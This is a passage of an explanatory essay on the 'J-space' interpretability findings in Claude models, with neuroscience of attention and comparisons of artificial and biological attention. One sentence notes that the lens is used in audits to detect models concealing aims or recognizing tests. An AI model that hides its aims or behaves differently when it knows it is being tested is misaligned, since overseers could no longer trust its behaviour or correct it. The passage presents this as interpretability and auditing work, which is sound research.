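The lens associates A with "spider" and does not pick up B, although B has three times A's effect in the first prompt. A readout therefore shows what an activation tends to make the model say across many contexts. Only an intervention can establish whether the activation affects the output in the current context.

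### The J-space

Each token has its own lens vector, a row of the matrix $W_U J_\ell$. There are more tokens than dimensions in the residual stream, so an unlimited mix of lens vectors could reproduce practically any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few at a time. They define the J-space as all the vectors of the form

$$\sum_{i \in S} c_i v_i, \qquad c_i \ge 0,\quad |S| \le k$$

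where $v_i$ is the lens vector of token $i$, $c_i$ is its strength, and $S$ is a set of at most $k$ tokens, usually no more than 25. Strengths can't be negative. The part of an activation that belongs to the J-space is the nearest vector of this form, and the rest of the activation lies outside. The J-space is thus not a separate group of neurons, since the same numbers in the residual stream also carry everything else.

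In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Anthropic model used for most of the experiments, the J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance of the activations. About 25 lens vectors were typically active at once, but they stood for fewer than 25 separate ideas. When the model read a long list of unrelated words, only about six of them were in the readout at any comma, and one or two at any single layer. When all 80 words on a list came from one category, such as animals, nearly all of them appeared in the readout once the model had read the first few. Many active vectors can therefore stand for one idea, in this case "animals".

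The readouts make sense only from about 38% to about 92% of the way through the network's layers. After that, they mostly give the next word of the output. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the early layers may contain reportable content that the lens fails to read.

One experiment that measured activations without the lens suggests that the boundary at layer 38 is real. The researchers blended the input vectors of two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". As the blend shifted from one country to the other, the activation in early layers moved smoothly between the two countries' usual activations. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one and then switched abruptly to the other.

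### Holding a concept in mind

Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about a crooked painting while working out 3² − 2. Partway through the word "crookedly", the readout contained "arithmetic" in earlier layers, then "nine" and finally "seven". None of these words appeared in the output. When they told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits, the readout contained "orange", along with words such as "thinking" and "imagery".

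Over many trials, the named concept almost never appeared in the J-space without an instruction, and it often appeared when the model was told to think about it. The concept appeared at a rate in between when the model was told to ignore it. So even an instruction to ignore a concept can bring it into the J-space.

The readout doesn't show whether "seven" affects later computation. "Seven" is probably incidental to copying the sentence, which requires no arithmetic, but it might be focal if the next question asked for the result.

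### Swapping one concept for another

To find out whether a model uses a concept, the researchers swapped the strengths of two lens vectors in an activation, which is a form of activation patching. If the activation contains the "spider" vector at strength 3 and the "ant" vector at strength 0.5, the swap sets "spider" to 0.5 and "ant" to 3. The part of the activation at right angles to both vectors stays the same. In the question about the animal that spins webs, the swap changed the model's answer from 8 to 6.

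On 50 two-step questions of this kind, swapping the unwritten intermediate concept produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. These swaps took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swaps of the answers, so the model seems to compute the answer from the intermediate concept. This timing is evidence against the alternative explanation that the "ant" vector contains some of the vector for "6", which would let the swap bypass the second step of reasoning.

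The researchers also constructed concept vectors without the lens, by averaging activations from prompts about the same concept. They split each vector into its J-space part and the remainder, and swapped each part separately. In the first experiment, the model had to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. In the second, it answered two-step questions. The table shows how often the new concept reached the model's top five answers in the first experiment, and how often the answer matching the new concept came first in the second.

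| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space content held at its normal values | 0% | 6% |

The J-space part made up 6% to 7% of the concept vectors' variance in the first experiment and about 10% to 15% in the second, yet it accounted for most of the effect on the model's output. The last row shows that the remainder affected the answer mainly by changing the J-space in later layers. The remainder still counts as focal flow for the questions where swapping it changed the answer, because it supplies content that the model then uses.

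One lens vector can also serve several tasks. The same swap of "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. In a larger test with countries, months, animals and number words, a swap produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present beforehand. A swap inserts the new concept only as strongly as the old one was present, which partly explains these failures. Swaps of number words usually failed, which may mean that the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or that the lens vectors for these words don't match the model's own representation.

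### One fact, several tasks

Two further experiments each gave the model the same text with different tasks. One used passages in languages such as Spanish, and the other used passages with lines of a fixed length.

| Information | Task | In the readout? | Did a swap change the output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Name the language | Yes | Yes, from "Spanish" to "French" |
| Language | Name a famous author who wrote in it | Yes | Yes, from García Márquez to Victor Hugo |
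| Language | Continue the passage | Yes | No |
| Language | Notice a sentence in another language | Yes | No |
| Line length | State the number of characters | Yes | Yes, from 46 to 65 |
| Line length | Give the first letter of that number | Yes | Yes, from F to S |
| Line length | Break the line in the right place | Almost never | No |

"Spanish" appeared in the readout about equally often for all four language tasks, but the swap affected only two of them. When the model continued the passage, it could report the J-space content about the language, but apparently did not need it. Line length was the opposite case. It is focal because the model needs it to break lines correctly, yet the model broke them correctly with hardly any trace of a number in the J-space. Whether a model can report information therefore does not show whether that information drives the present task.

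The evidence for the language tasks is incomplete because the researchers made the swap only at positions in the question, so the model could still have read the language from the passage, including from J-space content there. In the line-length experiment, they made the swap at every position, but the J-space contained little to swap when the model was only breaking lines. One experiment used only eight passages and the other only eleven.

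A test that Dehaene and Naccache suggested shows that the same content can matter much more for one instruction than for another. The model read a passage that implied France by mentioning croissants and the Louvre, then had to name either the implied country or a different one. Removing the "France" vector from the early workspace layers hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but it made the model fail about five times as often when told to avoid France. Removing the vector from later layers made "France" less likely under both instructions.

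If the lens showed "postcode" while the bank's model assessed an application, the auditor would know only that the model was disposed to mention it. If the lens showed nothing, the postcode could still affect the decision, the way line length affects line breaks. The lens could also miss a specific postcode because each lens vector stands for one token, and a postcode usually takes several. Gurnee and colleagues use the lens in audits to look for signs that a model has concealed aims or recognizes that a situation is a test.

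### Suppressing the J-space

A successful swap shows that later layers respond to the inserted concept, but it doesn't show how much the model normally depends on the J-space. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active lens vectors at every position, over a shorter or longer band of layers. They kept the vectors for the tokens the model was most likely to output next, so that the test would measure reasoning rather than the ability to say the answer.

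Even with the heaviest suppression, Sonnet 4.5 scored nearly as well as normal on multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment and grammar, and finding answers in a passage. Its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. It also did much worse at analogies, summaries, translation, sonnets and decoding a simple cipher, scoring well below an intact Haiku 4.5. Its performance on school mathematics problems dropped much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, presumably because written steps can replace intermediate results in the J-space.

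Most of the tasks on which performance held up require a single choice, while many of those on which it fell require longer text, where errors can accumulate. But length can't be the whole explanation, because performance fell on the two-step questions, which need only a short answer, and held up on the written-out mathematics, which needs many words.

Suppressing the J-space can also impair simple recall. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that don't involve the J-space. But suppressing it badly hurt performance on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that the model has to answer in its own words. Perhaps the model can recognise a fact among several choices without the J-space but needs it to produce the answer itself. Gurnee and colleagues concede that they can't yet predict which tasks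 will depend on the J-space.

### Attention heads that carry J-space content

Part of the J-space's influence depends on attention. The researchers scored each attention head in the workspace layers on how strongly it transmits lens vectors and how well it preserves their identity, and called the top 1% "broadcast heads". They then set the output of these heads to zero and compared the results with zeroing equal numbers of random heads from the same layers.

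| Measure | Broadcast heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the top 25 readout tokens that remain, at the most affected layers | 67% | 86% |
| Positions where the most likely next token changes | 5% | 2% |

In a separate test, the researchers inserted a concept while the model was reading a prompt and asked it to report any thought that seemed to come from outside. The model named the concept in 54% of trials with all heads intact, but in only 9% without the broadcast heads. Removing random heads did not reduce the rate. The flow through the broadcast heads therefore drives this kind of report, but at most positions in ordinary text, removing it does not change the most likely next word.

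These scores measure what a head can copy, because they come from its value and output matrices. They don't include its attention weights, so they can't show when the head copies. Gurnee and colleagues also have no mechanistic explanation of how information enters the J-space.

### Whether the J-space is a workspace

Anthropic invited three commentaries on the work. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the neuronal version of global workspace theory, call the finding a landmark in consciousness research. They read early drafts and objected that nobody had shown *ignition*, the sudden all-or-nothing entry of information that the theory predicts, and that 25 concepts were far more than the three or four that human working memory holds. Some of their objections led to new experiments, and the later experiments on blended countries and word lists partly answer both points. The transformer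 still differs from the brain in having no recurrent loops.

In the second commentary, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues distinguish three claims. The weakest is that some representations are available for report and flexible reasoning, and they consider the evidence for it strong. A stronger claim, which they consider unproven, is that shared mechanisms join these representations into a single stream. The strongest is that the stream connects specialised modules, as the theory describes. They note that Gurnee and colleagues don't claim to have found such modules.

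Their main reason is that the lens itself may create some of the apparent unity. It selects directions that have a large average effect on later words, so it isn't surprising that they influence many parts of the network. Some could influence arithmetic and others creative writing, through unrelated mechanisms. This objection applies best to measurements of how widely lens vectors connect to other components. It doesn't explain why the same swap of countries gives appropriate answers to several questions.

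Butlin, Shiller and colleagues also distinguish access to information from subjective experience. They think the results should modestly raise the probability that language models have experiences, but they remain highly uncertain. Hugging Face's *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article, concludes that the work does not show whether language models have subjective experience.

### Attempts to repeat the results

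Nanda, who leads a team in the same field at Google DeepMind, wrote the third commentary. He is convinced that models store intermediate results in a kind of working memory, and he regards the J-space as a useful approximation of it. Because the approximation is rough, removing a lens vector may remove only part of a concept. So a failed swap or ablation, including one in the language experiment, can be a false negative.

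Nanda and two collaborators repeated several experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public weights, averaging over 25 prompts instead of 1,000. Swaps had a weak effect on what the model reported, and instructions to hold a concept in mind worked moderately well. Multilingual tests also succeeded, but tests of planning in poetry and of arithmetic failed. Nanda suggests that these failures may be due to a mistake by his team or to the model's lesser ability.

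The two-step questions are a more important exception. In Qwen, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. If "France" and "Paris" have similar vectors, replacing "France" may change the answer because it also replaces part of "Paris". Nanda thinks his questions were too easy to require two real steps. His result doesn't overturn the Claude experiments, where the order of the layers counts against the explanation that the vectors overlap. But the most direct evidence for silent reasoning still lacks independent confirmation.

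The lens can only label concepts that have a single token in the model's vocabulary. Qwen has single Chinese tokens for phrases such as "what does this mean", and these appeared in readouts of ambiguous sentences. Pushing activations away from them made the model less likely to recognise puns and wordplay, although simply removing them had little effect. A model without such tokens might do the same processing, but the lens would have no token to label it with. Even when the tokens exist, a readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates them.

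*J Lens a failed replication on GPT 2* (2026) reports a clearer failure. With a lens averaged over 150 texts, the correct answer ranked 11,184th among the possible tokens at the first layer and 405th at the ninth. It reached single digits only at the last layer tested, and the logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested. The small number of texts is probably not the cause, because Nanda notes that ten prompts worked almost as well as 1,000 in the original paper's tests. GPT-2 is far smaller and older than Claude, and Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know whether small models have the same kind of J-space. In July 2026, Lin and Chanin announced in *Welcome to the J-Space* that the lens was available for 12 models, including versions of Gemma and Llama, which makes it easier for other researchers to find out.

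## How the brain selects information, and how that is measured

One assumption of global workspace theory is that a brain takes in far more than it can use at once, so it has to select. Psychologists call this selection attention. People can attend to a location (the left side of a screen), a feature (anything red), an object (one face in a crowd) or a moment (the instant when a ball will arrive). What they select then guides what they do, such as pressing a button, remembering a number or answering a question.

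Attention in this sense is a property of a person or an animal. Experimenters detect it in behaviour and also find correlated changes in neurons. Those changes may help produce the behaviour or merely accompany it, and neuroscientists have found these possibilities as hard to tell apart as focal and incidental flows in a trained network.

### The cueing experiment

Michael Posner and colleagues developed the standard test of visual attention in the 1970s. A person looks at a central point throughout. An arrow points left or right, and shortly afterwards a target appears on one side. The arrow points to the correct side on most trials, perhaps 80%. People respond faster and more accurately after a correct arrow than after a cue that gives no information, and they do worse after an incorrect arrow. Because their eyes haven't moved, the benefit can't come from looking straight at the target.

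A cue can raise the number of targets people detect for two reasons. They may see better at the cued place, or they may just be readier to report a target there. Experimenters separate the two by also counting false alarms, the trials on which someone reports a target that wasn't there. Sensitivity is

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $H$ is the hit rate, $F$ is the false-alarm rate, and $z$ converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of the bell curve. Someone with 80% hits and 20% false alarms has a $d'$ of 1.68. If a cue raises hits to 90% but false alarms to 34%, $d'$ is 1.69, so the person has only become more willing to say yes. If false alarms stay at 20%, $d'$ rises to 2.12, and the person really does detect more.

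Neurons in visual cortex usually respond more strongly to a stimulus when a cue has directed attention to it. The factor by which the response grows is called the gain. In V4, an area midway through visual processing, attention also reduces slow fluctuations that many neurons share. Averaging over neurons can't remove shared fluctuations, so reducing them improves the combined signal substantially more than the stronger responses do. In a task designed to separate sensitivity from willingness to respond, the changes in V4 correlated with sensitivity. All of this evidence is correlational, so it can't rule out that the changes in V4 are a by-product of attention.

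### Competition between stimuli

Desimone and Duncan proposed in *Neural Mechanisms of Selective Visual Attention* (1995) that stimuli compete for neurons' responses and that attention biases the competition. The bias can come from the task, as when someone looks for a red coat, or from the stimulus, as when a light flashes.

The competition is easiest to see in a neuron whose receptive field, the part of the scene it responds to, contains two stimuli. Suppose the neuron fires 40 times a second for a red bar alone and 10 times for a green bar alone. When both are present, it typically fires at a rate in between, say 25. Attending to the red bar moves the rate towards 40, and attending to the green bar moves it towards 10. Attention therefore makes the neuron respond more as if the other bar weren't there, even when that lowers its activity.

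*The Normalization Model of Attention* (Reynolds and Heeger, 2009) expresses the competition as a division. In a simplified form, the response of neurons driven by stimulus $i$ is

$$R_i = \frac{A_i E_i}{\sigma + \sum_j A_j E_j}$$

Here $E_i$ is the drive from the stimulus, which grows with its contrast, and $A_i$ is the factor by which attention multiplies that drive. The sum in the denominator runs over all nearby stimuli, and the constant $\sigma$ limits the response to weak stimuli. In the full model, $A$ and $E$ are maps over locations and features, and the sum is a weighted sum over neighbouring neurons.

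Suppose two stimuli each have a drive of 10, $\sigma$ is 5, and attention triples the drive of the stimulus it selects.

| | No attention | Attention to stimulus 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Response to stimulus 1, shown alone | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Response to stimulus 1, with stimulus 2 present | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Response to stimulus 2, with stimulus 1 present | 0.40 | 0.22 |

Attention raises the response to stimulus 1 by 29% when it is alone and by 67% when it has a competitor. With these numbers, attention exactly cancels the competitor's effect. The response to stimulus 2 falls even though its own drive and attention factor are unchanged, much as raising one match score in a softmax lowers the other weights.

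Reynolds and Heeger wanted to explain why some experiments had found that attention mainly helped with faint stimuli, while others had found that it multiplied responses at every contrast. The formula gives both results. For a stimulus alone, attention raises the response from 0.17 to 0.38 at a drive of 1, but only from 0.95 to 0.98 at a drive of 100, where it multiplies the denominator almost as much as the numerator. If the stimulus is large, attention covers only its centre, and the unattended surround adds nine times the centre's drive to the denominator, then attention multiplies the response by about 2.6 at a drive of 1 and 2.5 at a drive of 100. So whether attention seems to help mainly faint stimuli or all stimuli can depend on the stimulus's size relative to the attended area.

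The model predicts how neurons respond once attention has selected something, but it doesn't explain how the brain sets $A$. A good fit to recorded responses also doesn't show that the stronger responses improve behaviour.

### Silencing the superior colliculus

The superior colliculus, a structure on the roof of the midbrain, contains a map of visual space and helps direct eye and head movements. Krauzlis, Lovejoy and Zénon (2013), in *Superior Colliculus and Visual Spatial Attention*, review evidence that it also helps select what an animal responds to, even when the eyes stay still.

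Some of that evidence comes from stimulating one site in a monkey's colliculus with a current too weak to move its eyes. The monkey became better and faster at detecting a change at the matching place in the scene, not just more likely to report one. A visual cue pointing to that place has almost exactly the same effect.

Other experiments silenced part of the colliculus with a drug. In one, monkeys had to follow one of two moving targets with their eyes. When the correct target started in the affected part of the scene, silencing cut correct choices from 66% to 15%. When the distracter started there, correct choices rose from 71% to 96%. A drug that merely made the monkeys drowsy or clumsy wouldn't have improved their performance.

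In 2010, Lovejoy and Krauzlis found a similar pattern in monkeys that had to judge the motion of a cued patch of dots and ignore a second patch, the foil. When the cued patch was in the affected region, the monkeys tended to report the motion of the foil. When the cued patch appeared alone, they judged its motion nearly as well as before, so they could still see the motion but based their answer on the wrong patch when the foil was present.

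*Attention deficits without cortical neuronal deficits* (Zénon and Krauzlis, 2012) tested the obvious explanation for how the colliculus influences attention, which was that it strengthens responses in visual cortex. A coloured cue told a monkey which of two patches of moving dots to watch. After an unpredictable delay, one patch changed direction. The monkey had to press a button if the cued patch changed and do nothing if the other one did. Zénon and Krauzlis recorded neurons in two cortical areas that process motion, the middle temporal area (MT) and the medial superior temporal area (MST). They recorded the same neurons before and after injecting the colliculus with muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons.

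When the cued patch was in the affected region, the monkeys became much worse at detecting when it changed direction. They had no trouble pressing the button when the cued patch was on the other side. Yet neurons in MT and MST distinguished cued from uncued patches as clearly as before, and their response to the change in direction was intact. Krauzlis and colleagues report that every major sign of attention in these areas remained.

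The experiment shows that the signs of attention in MT and MST are not *sufficient* for attentive behaviour, but they may still be necessary. The monkeys might need both the stronger cortical responses and some later step that depends on the colliculus. To test this, an experimenter would have to remove the cortical changes while leaving the colliculus and the rest of the cortical response intact. Muscimol instead inactivated the colliculus and left the cortical changes in place.

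### Where the colliculus has its effect

If visual cortex still had the information, some later stage must have failed to use it. Krauzlis and colleagues suggested the basal ganglia. These structures below the cortex help select actions, and they receive signals from the colliculus through the thalamus. *Attention-related modulation of caudate neurons depends on superior colliculus activity* (2020) tested the idea in two macaques by silencing the colliculus and recording from the caudate nucleus, part of the basal ganglia. The silencing disrupted the attention-related changes in caudate activity. The paper proposes that the monkeys missed cued changes because their basal ganglia no longer properly registered which stimulus was relevant.

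Parts of the cortex also depend on the colliculus. Brain scans of monkeys with a silenced colliculus had pointed to a small region on the floor of the superior temporal sulcus, a groove in the temporal lobe. Bogadhi and Katz recorded neurons there and found that silencing the colliculus reduced the neurons' attention-related changes, their response to relevant events and even their preference for particular objects. In a conference poster, *Effects of inactivating primate superior colliculus on frontal eye field neurons*, Katz and Krauzlis (2025) also found weaker attention-related changes in the frontal eye fields, a prefrontal region that helps to control attention and eye movements. Hit rates were lower too.

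The poster reports a change in the frontal eye fields, which complicates an argument from 2013. Krauzlis and colleagues had doubted that the crucial change took place there, because these fields send signals back to visual cortex, so a change in them should have shown up in MT and MST. Either the feedback is weaker than they assumed, or it doesn't carry the part of the signal that the colliculus supports.

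Each of these experiments shows that the colliculus has a causal effect on behaviour and on activity elsewhere. The link between that activity and the behaviour remains correlational, because silencing the colliculus could have disturbed the two separately. Bollimunta, Bogadhi and Krauzlis (2018), in *Comparing frontal eye field and superior colliculus contributions to covert spatial attention*, found that silencing either structure could impair attention. They compared the strength of the two manipulations by measuring how much each altered rapid eye movements. To impair attention, silencing the frontal eye fields had to alter eye movements twice as much as silencing the colliculus did.

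Silencing a brain area can also produce false negatives. The firing of neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) tracks a monkey's decisions about motion, but in an earlier experiment, monkeys decided just as well with the area silenced. Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation*, found that silencing did bias the monkeys' decisions, but that the bias faded over 30 minutes and over successive experiments as the brain compensated. An average over a long session could miss this effect, just as ablation can miss an attention head's role when other heads take it over. Faster methods reduce the problem. Katz, Bohlen and colleagues (2025) used light to disturb genetically modified neurons and caused attention deficits that were brief and confined to one part of the scene.

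### Dimensions that reach the next area

The colliculus experiments show that a strong signal in one area is not necessarily used in another. Semedo and colleagues studied this distinction in *Cortical Areas Interact through a Communication Subspace* (2019) by recording many neurons at once in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and V2, the next one, in anaesthetised monkeys. A monkey's neurons respond a little differently each time it sees the same image. Semedo and colleagues subtracted the average response to each image and tested which of the remaining fluctuations in V1 predicted those in V2.

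Suppose a V2 neuron adds up the activity of two V1 neurons. If one rises by 5 and the other falls by 5, V1 activity changes considerably, but the V2 neuron's input stays the same. If both rise by 1, V1 activity changes much less, but the input rises by 2. The V2 neuron can respond to changes in the sum but not in the difference. The activity of a hundred V1 neurons can vary in a hundred independent directions, and V2 may respond to only a few of them.

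To count these directions, Semedo and colleagues used reduced-rank regression. Ordinary regression predicts V2 from V1 with a table of weights $B$:

$$\hat{Y} = XB, \qquad \text{rank}(B) \le m$$

where $X$ holds the V1 fluctuations, one row per trial, and $\hat{Y}$ holds the predictions for V2. Limiting the rank to $m$ means that the prediction may use only $m$ weighted sums of the V1 neurons. The researchers looked for the smallest $m$ that predicted V2 about as well as the unrestricted table did.

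A small number of directions in V1 activity was enough to predict V2's fluctuations. Semedo and colleagues call these directions the communication subspace. They were not the directions in which V1 fluctuated most, so V2's fluctuations were not just a weaker copy of V1's largest ones. Predicting one group of V1 neurons from another took more directions, so the small number isn't simply a feature of V1 activity.

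V1 fluctuations outside the communication subspace appear incidental to V2, as far as linear prediction can detect. They could still drive a task through another area that receives signals from V1. The result is also correlational. If a third area sent the same fluctuating signal to both V1 and V2, V1 activity would predict V2 activity even along directions that don't affect V2. Unlike M-information flow, which concerns a chosen variable, a communication subspace doesn't show what the shared fluctuations represent.

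### Changing the channel or what passes through it

Attention could affect communication between two areas in two ways. It could change the channel, so that the receiving area responds to different or more dimensions of the sender's activity. In the two-neuron example, the V2 neuron would switch from responding to the sum to responding to the difference. Attention could also leave the channel unchanged but transmit more of the relevant signal through it. The V2 neuron would then still respond to the sum, but its activity would track the sum more closely.

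Srinath, Ruff and Cohen compared these possibilities in *Attention improves information flow between neuronal populations without changing the communication subspace* (2021). They recorded from MT and the superior colliculus while monkeys switched attention between locations. When the monkeys attended to the part of the scene that both groups of neurons covered, activity in MT predicted fluctuations in the colliculus better. Neither the number of shared dimensions nor the strength of correlations between pairs of neurons changed in a way that could explain the improvement, so the results support the second possibility.

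Zénon and Krauzlis studied the same two structures, and the two results are consistent. Attention could depend on how closely activity in later structures follows activity in MT, which would explain why silencing the colliculus disrupted behaviour while MT activity stayed normal. But Srinath and colleagues did not intervene, and the colliculus also predicted MT better under attention, so their result doesn't show which way the extra information travelled or whether the monkeys needed it.

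### Attention to a moment

When attention selects one of two locations, the brain can favour the neurons that respond to that location. It can't do this for two stimuli that appear at the same place, one just after the other. In *Dynamic cortical routing mediates temporal attention*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026) suggest that the brain instead changes the time at which it passes on information about each stimulus.

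Ten people saw two striped patches at the same spot, each for 50 milliseconds, with the second starting 300 milliseconds after the first. A tone beforehand indicated which patch to attend to. The stripes in each patch were nearly vertical or nearly horizontal, and a second tone indicated which patch to judge as leaning clockwise or anticlockwise. The two tones matched on 75% of the trials on which the first tone singled out one patch, and people answered faster and more accurately when the tones matched.

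The researchers recorded the magnetic fields of the brain and estimated the activity in 68 regions of the cortex. Their analysis had four steps:

1. In each region, train a classifier to tell from the activity whether a patch was nearly vertical or nearly horizontal, and measure its accuracy every 5 milliseconds.
2. Average the resulting accuracy curves over all 20 recording sessions.
3. Within a sliding window of 50 milliseconds, correlate the curves of every pair of regions.
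4. Give each region a score for how similar its curve is to all the others.

The score in the last step, closeness centrality, is

$$C_i = \frac{N-1}{\sum_{j \ne i} (1 - r_{ij})}$$

where $N$ is the number of regions and $r_{ij}$ is the correlation between regions $i$ and $j$. If a region correlates at 0.5 with every other region, it scores 2, and at 0.75 it scores 4.

This score can change when average accuracy doesn't. Suppose the accuracy in one region is 52%, 56%, 54% and 58% at four successive moments, and in another it is 51%, 55%, 53% and 57%. The correlation between the two regions is 1. If the second region's values came in the order 57%, 53%, 55% and 51%, its average would be the same but the correlation would be −1.

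For the first patch, attention changed the pattern of scores across the brain in three periods after the patch appeared: 50 to 130 milliseconds, 250 to 335 milliseconds (just before the second patch appeared), and 625 to 730 milliseconds. For the second patch, scores rose within about 100 milliseconds in the left occipital lobe, where visual processing begins, and in the left temporal lobe. When people attended to the first patch instead, the early peak for the second patch came about 60 milliseconds later.

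In the lobes where attention raised the scores, it did not significantly change how accurately the classifiers decoded the patches. Zhu and colleagues infer that attention altered how regions shared the information without strengthening it locally. In an earlier analysis of the same recordings, however, they found that attention improved decoding in left frontal and cingulate regions just before the second patch. They suspect that the two patches compete for access to these regions.

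They also compared the occipital lobe's accuracy curve from the first 150 milliseconds with later curves from two memory regions near the hippocampus. For attended patches, the similarity rose and fell about four times a second, which they interpret as a rhythmic replay of the early signal. They looked for a rhythm after noticing one in the data, and the 900 milliseconds they analysed were too short for four full cycles.

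The study is correlational, and "routing" is an interpretation of the correlations. Two regions can become better at distinguishing the patches at the same moments because a third region supplies information to both, without the two exchanging anything. The correlations don't show the direction of any influence between regions. The researchers also computed them from averaged curves with ten points per window, so they don't show that information in two regions rose and fell together on individual trials. Estimates of where a magnetic signal comes from are typically off by about 2 centimetres and spread over about 4, so nearby regions may also look alike because their estimated signals include the same source.

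Another limitation is that the classifiers decoded only whether a patch was nearly vertical or nearly horizontal, while people had to judge which way it leaned. The decoded information may help someone judge the lean, but it doesn't determine the answer.

A causal test would disrupt the left frontal regions just before the second patch appears and check whether people get worse at judging the first. For attention to locations, there is evidence that small groups of neurons can control selection. *Ancient Brainstem Neurons That Help The Brain Ignore Distractions* (Toshniwal Paharia, 2026) describes work by Kothari and colleagues, who conclude that such attention requires a group of evolutionarily old neurons in the brainstem.

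## Where artificial attention differs from biological attention

People who attend to one place see better there and tend to miss what happens elsewhere. An attention head in a transformer computes a weighted average. Both are called attention, but whether a high attention weight is a sign that a model is focusing on something depends on which properties the two share.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), defines attention as the ability to focus cognitive resources on particular stimuli, thoughts or task demands. This definition covers what a system can do and leaves open how it does it, so attention heads are neither necessary nor sufficient for being good at attention.

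### Seven properties compared

| Property | Attention in people and animals | Attention in a transformer |
|---|---|---|
| What it selects | Locations, features, objects or moments | Token positions, chosen separately by every head at every position |
| Capacity | Small: a person can use only a few things at once | Weights sum to 1 within a head, but many heads work in parallel |
| Competition | Stimuli compete for the responses of the same neurons | Tokens compete within one head, and heads don't compete with each other |
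| What happens to the rest | Responses to it usually weaken, and the person may not notice it | It stays where it was, and other heads can still read it |
| Effect on the signal | Mostly scales a neuron's response up or down | Mixes content from several positions into another position |
| Control | Current goals, and sudden or striking events | Match scores computed from the text, including any instructions |
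| Time course | Builds up, shifts and fades, with feedback from later areas to earlier ones | One forward pass per token, with no path from later layers back to earlier ones |

The most important difference is capacity. *How attention-like behavior emerges in an artificial neural network* (Chapman and Denison, 2025) describes an early demonstration of the limit on human attention by the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz. In a dark room, he kept his eyes on the centre of a page of text, attended to an area off to the side, and lit the page for an instant. He made out several groups of letters in that area but missed most letters elsewhere, even some near the centre.

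Attention weights must sum to 1, which imposes a similar limit within each head but not across heads. Llama-3-8B has 1,024 heads, so 200 different tokens could each receive the full weight of five heads. Mudarisov and colleagues found that most heads need only a few tokens, but that doesn't measure how many the model can take in. The J-space, which seems to hold only a few ideas at a time, is a closer counterpart to the human limit than any attention head.

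A low attention weight also leaves the token's own vector unchanged. One head may give a token a weight of 0.01 while another head in the same layer gives it 0.9. In visual cortex, by contrast, attending to a red bar weakens a neuron's response to the green bar beside it. Part of this difference comes from the task, because the letters in Helmholtz's experiment disappeared when the light went out, whereas a model's prompt stays available. Someone with a printed page could look again, though that would take time.

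Biological attention mostly strengthens a signal where it already is. If attention raises a neuron's firing from 10 to 13 spikes a second, the neuron still responds to the same stimulus. A transformer's attention head instead copies content to another position and mixes it with content from other tokens. Multiplying each value by its weight resembles a change in gain, but adding the results together is more like routing information between brain areas, which neuroscientists find much harder to measure than gain.

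Artificial and biological attention are more alike in how goals control them. A head's queries depend on everything earlier heads have gathered, including instructions. In the banana question that Kamath and colleagues studied, changing the colour in the queries of certain heads was enough to change the answer. People can also change what they look for without training, as when they learn the colour of the car picking them up.

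Artificial and biological attention also differ in timing. In the brain, later stages of processing can send signals back to earlier ones, but within a single pass through a transformer, a late layer can't change what an early layer attends to. A model that writes out its reasoning partly makes up for this, because each new token starts another pass that can attend to everything written so far. This gives the model a slow form of recurrence, but only through the text it has already produced and the activations stored with that text.

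### Softmax as divisive normalization

The strongest argument that artificial attention resembles biological attention is mathematical. *Softplus Attention with Re-weighting Boosts Length Extrapolation in Large Language Models* (Gao, Spratling and Gionfrida, 2026) points out that softmax has the same form as divisive normalization, the formula neuroscientists use for competition between stimuli. Both divide each item's strength by a total that includes the strengths of all its competitors. In softmax, a token's strength is the exponential of its match score.

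In Reynolds and Heeger's model of biological attention, attention multiplies a stimulus's drive, perhaps by 3. Artificial attention has an equivalent, because adding 1.1 to a token's match score multiplies the exponential of that score by about 3, with the same effect on the token's competitors.

The brain formula differs from softmax in having a constant σ in its denominator. With σ at 5, two stimuli with a drive of 10 each produce responses of 0.40. If both fade to a drive of 1, the responses drop to 0.14. In softmax, two tokens with equal match scores get weights of 0.5 each, whether the scores are high or low. A visual neuron can therefore respond weakly when there is little to see, while the weights in a standard attention head always sum to 1.

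An attention sink can supply the missing constant. If the sink has a match score of $s_0$ and a value vector of zero, every other token gets the weight

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(s_i)}{\exp(s_0) + \sum_j \exp(s_j)}$$

and $\exp(s_0)$ plays the part of σ, as long as the sink's score stays about the same. A high weight on the sink is therefore almost the opposite of focus, since it is highest when the head has found nothing to use.

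Gao and colleagues are more concerned that softmax never gives a token a weight of exactly zero, which they compare to a brain with too much background firing. They replace the exponential with a gentler function and add a second step, which removes every token whose weight is below average. If five tokens have weights of 0.50, 0.30, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04, the second step multiplies each by five and subtracts 1, which leaves 1.5 and 0.5 for the first two and negative numbers for the rest. It sets the negative numbers to zero, raises the others to a power, and rescales them to sum to 1. If the power is 2, the final weights are 0.9, 0.1 and three zeros.

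Gao and colleagues trained models of 124 million parameters on texts of 1,024 tokens. With the new method, the loss stayed nearly constant on texts up to 16 times as long. This supports the idea that silencing irrelevant tokens helps in long texts. It is weak evidence for the comparison with the brain, because the method also changes how match scores scale with length, and the researchers say they separated the two steps mainly for engineering reasons.

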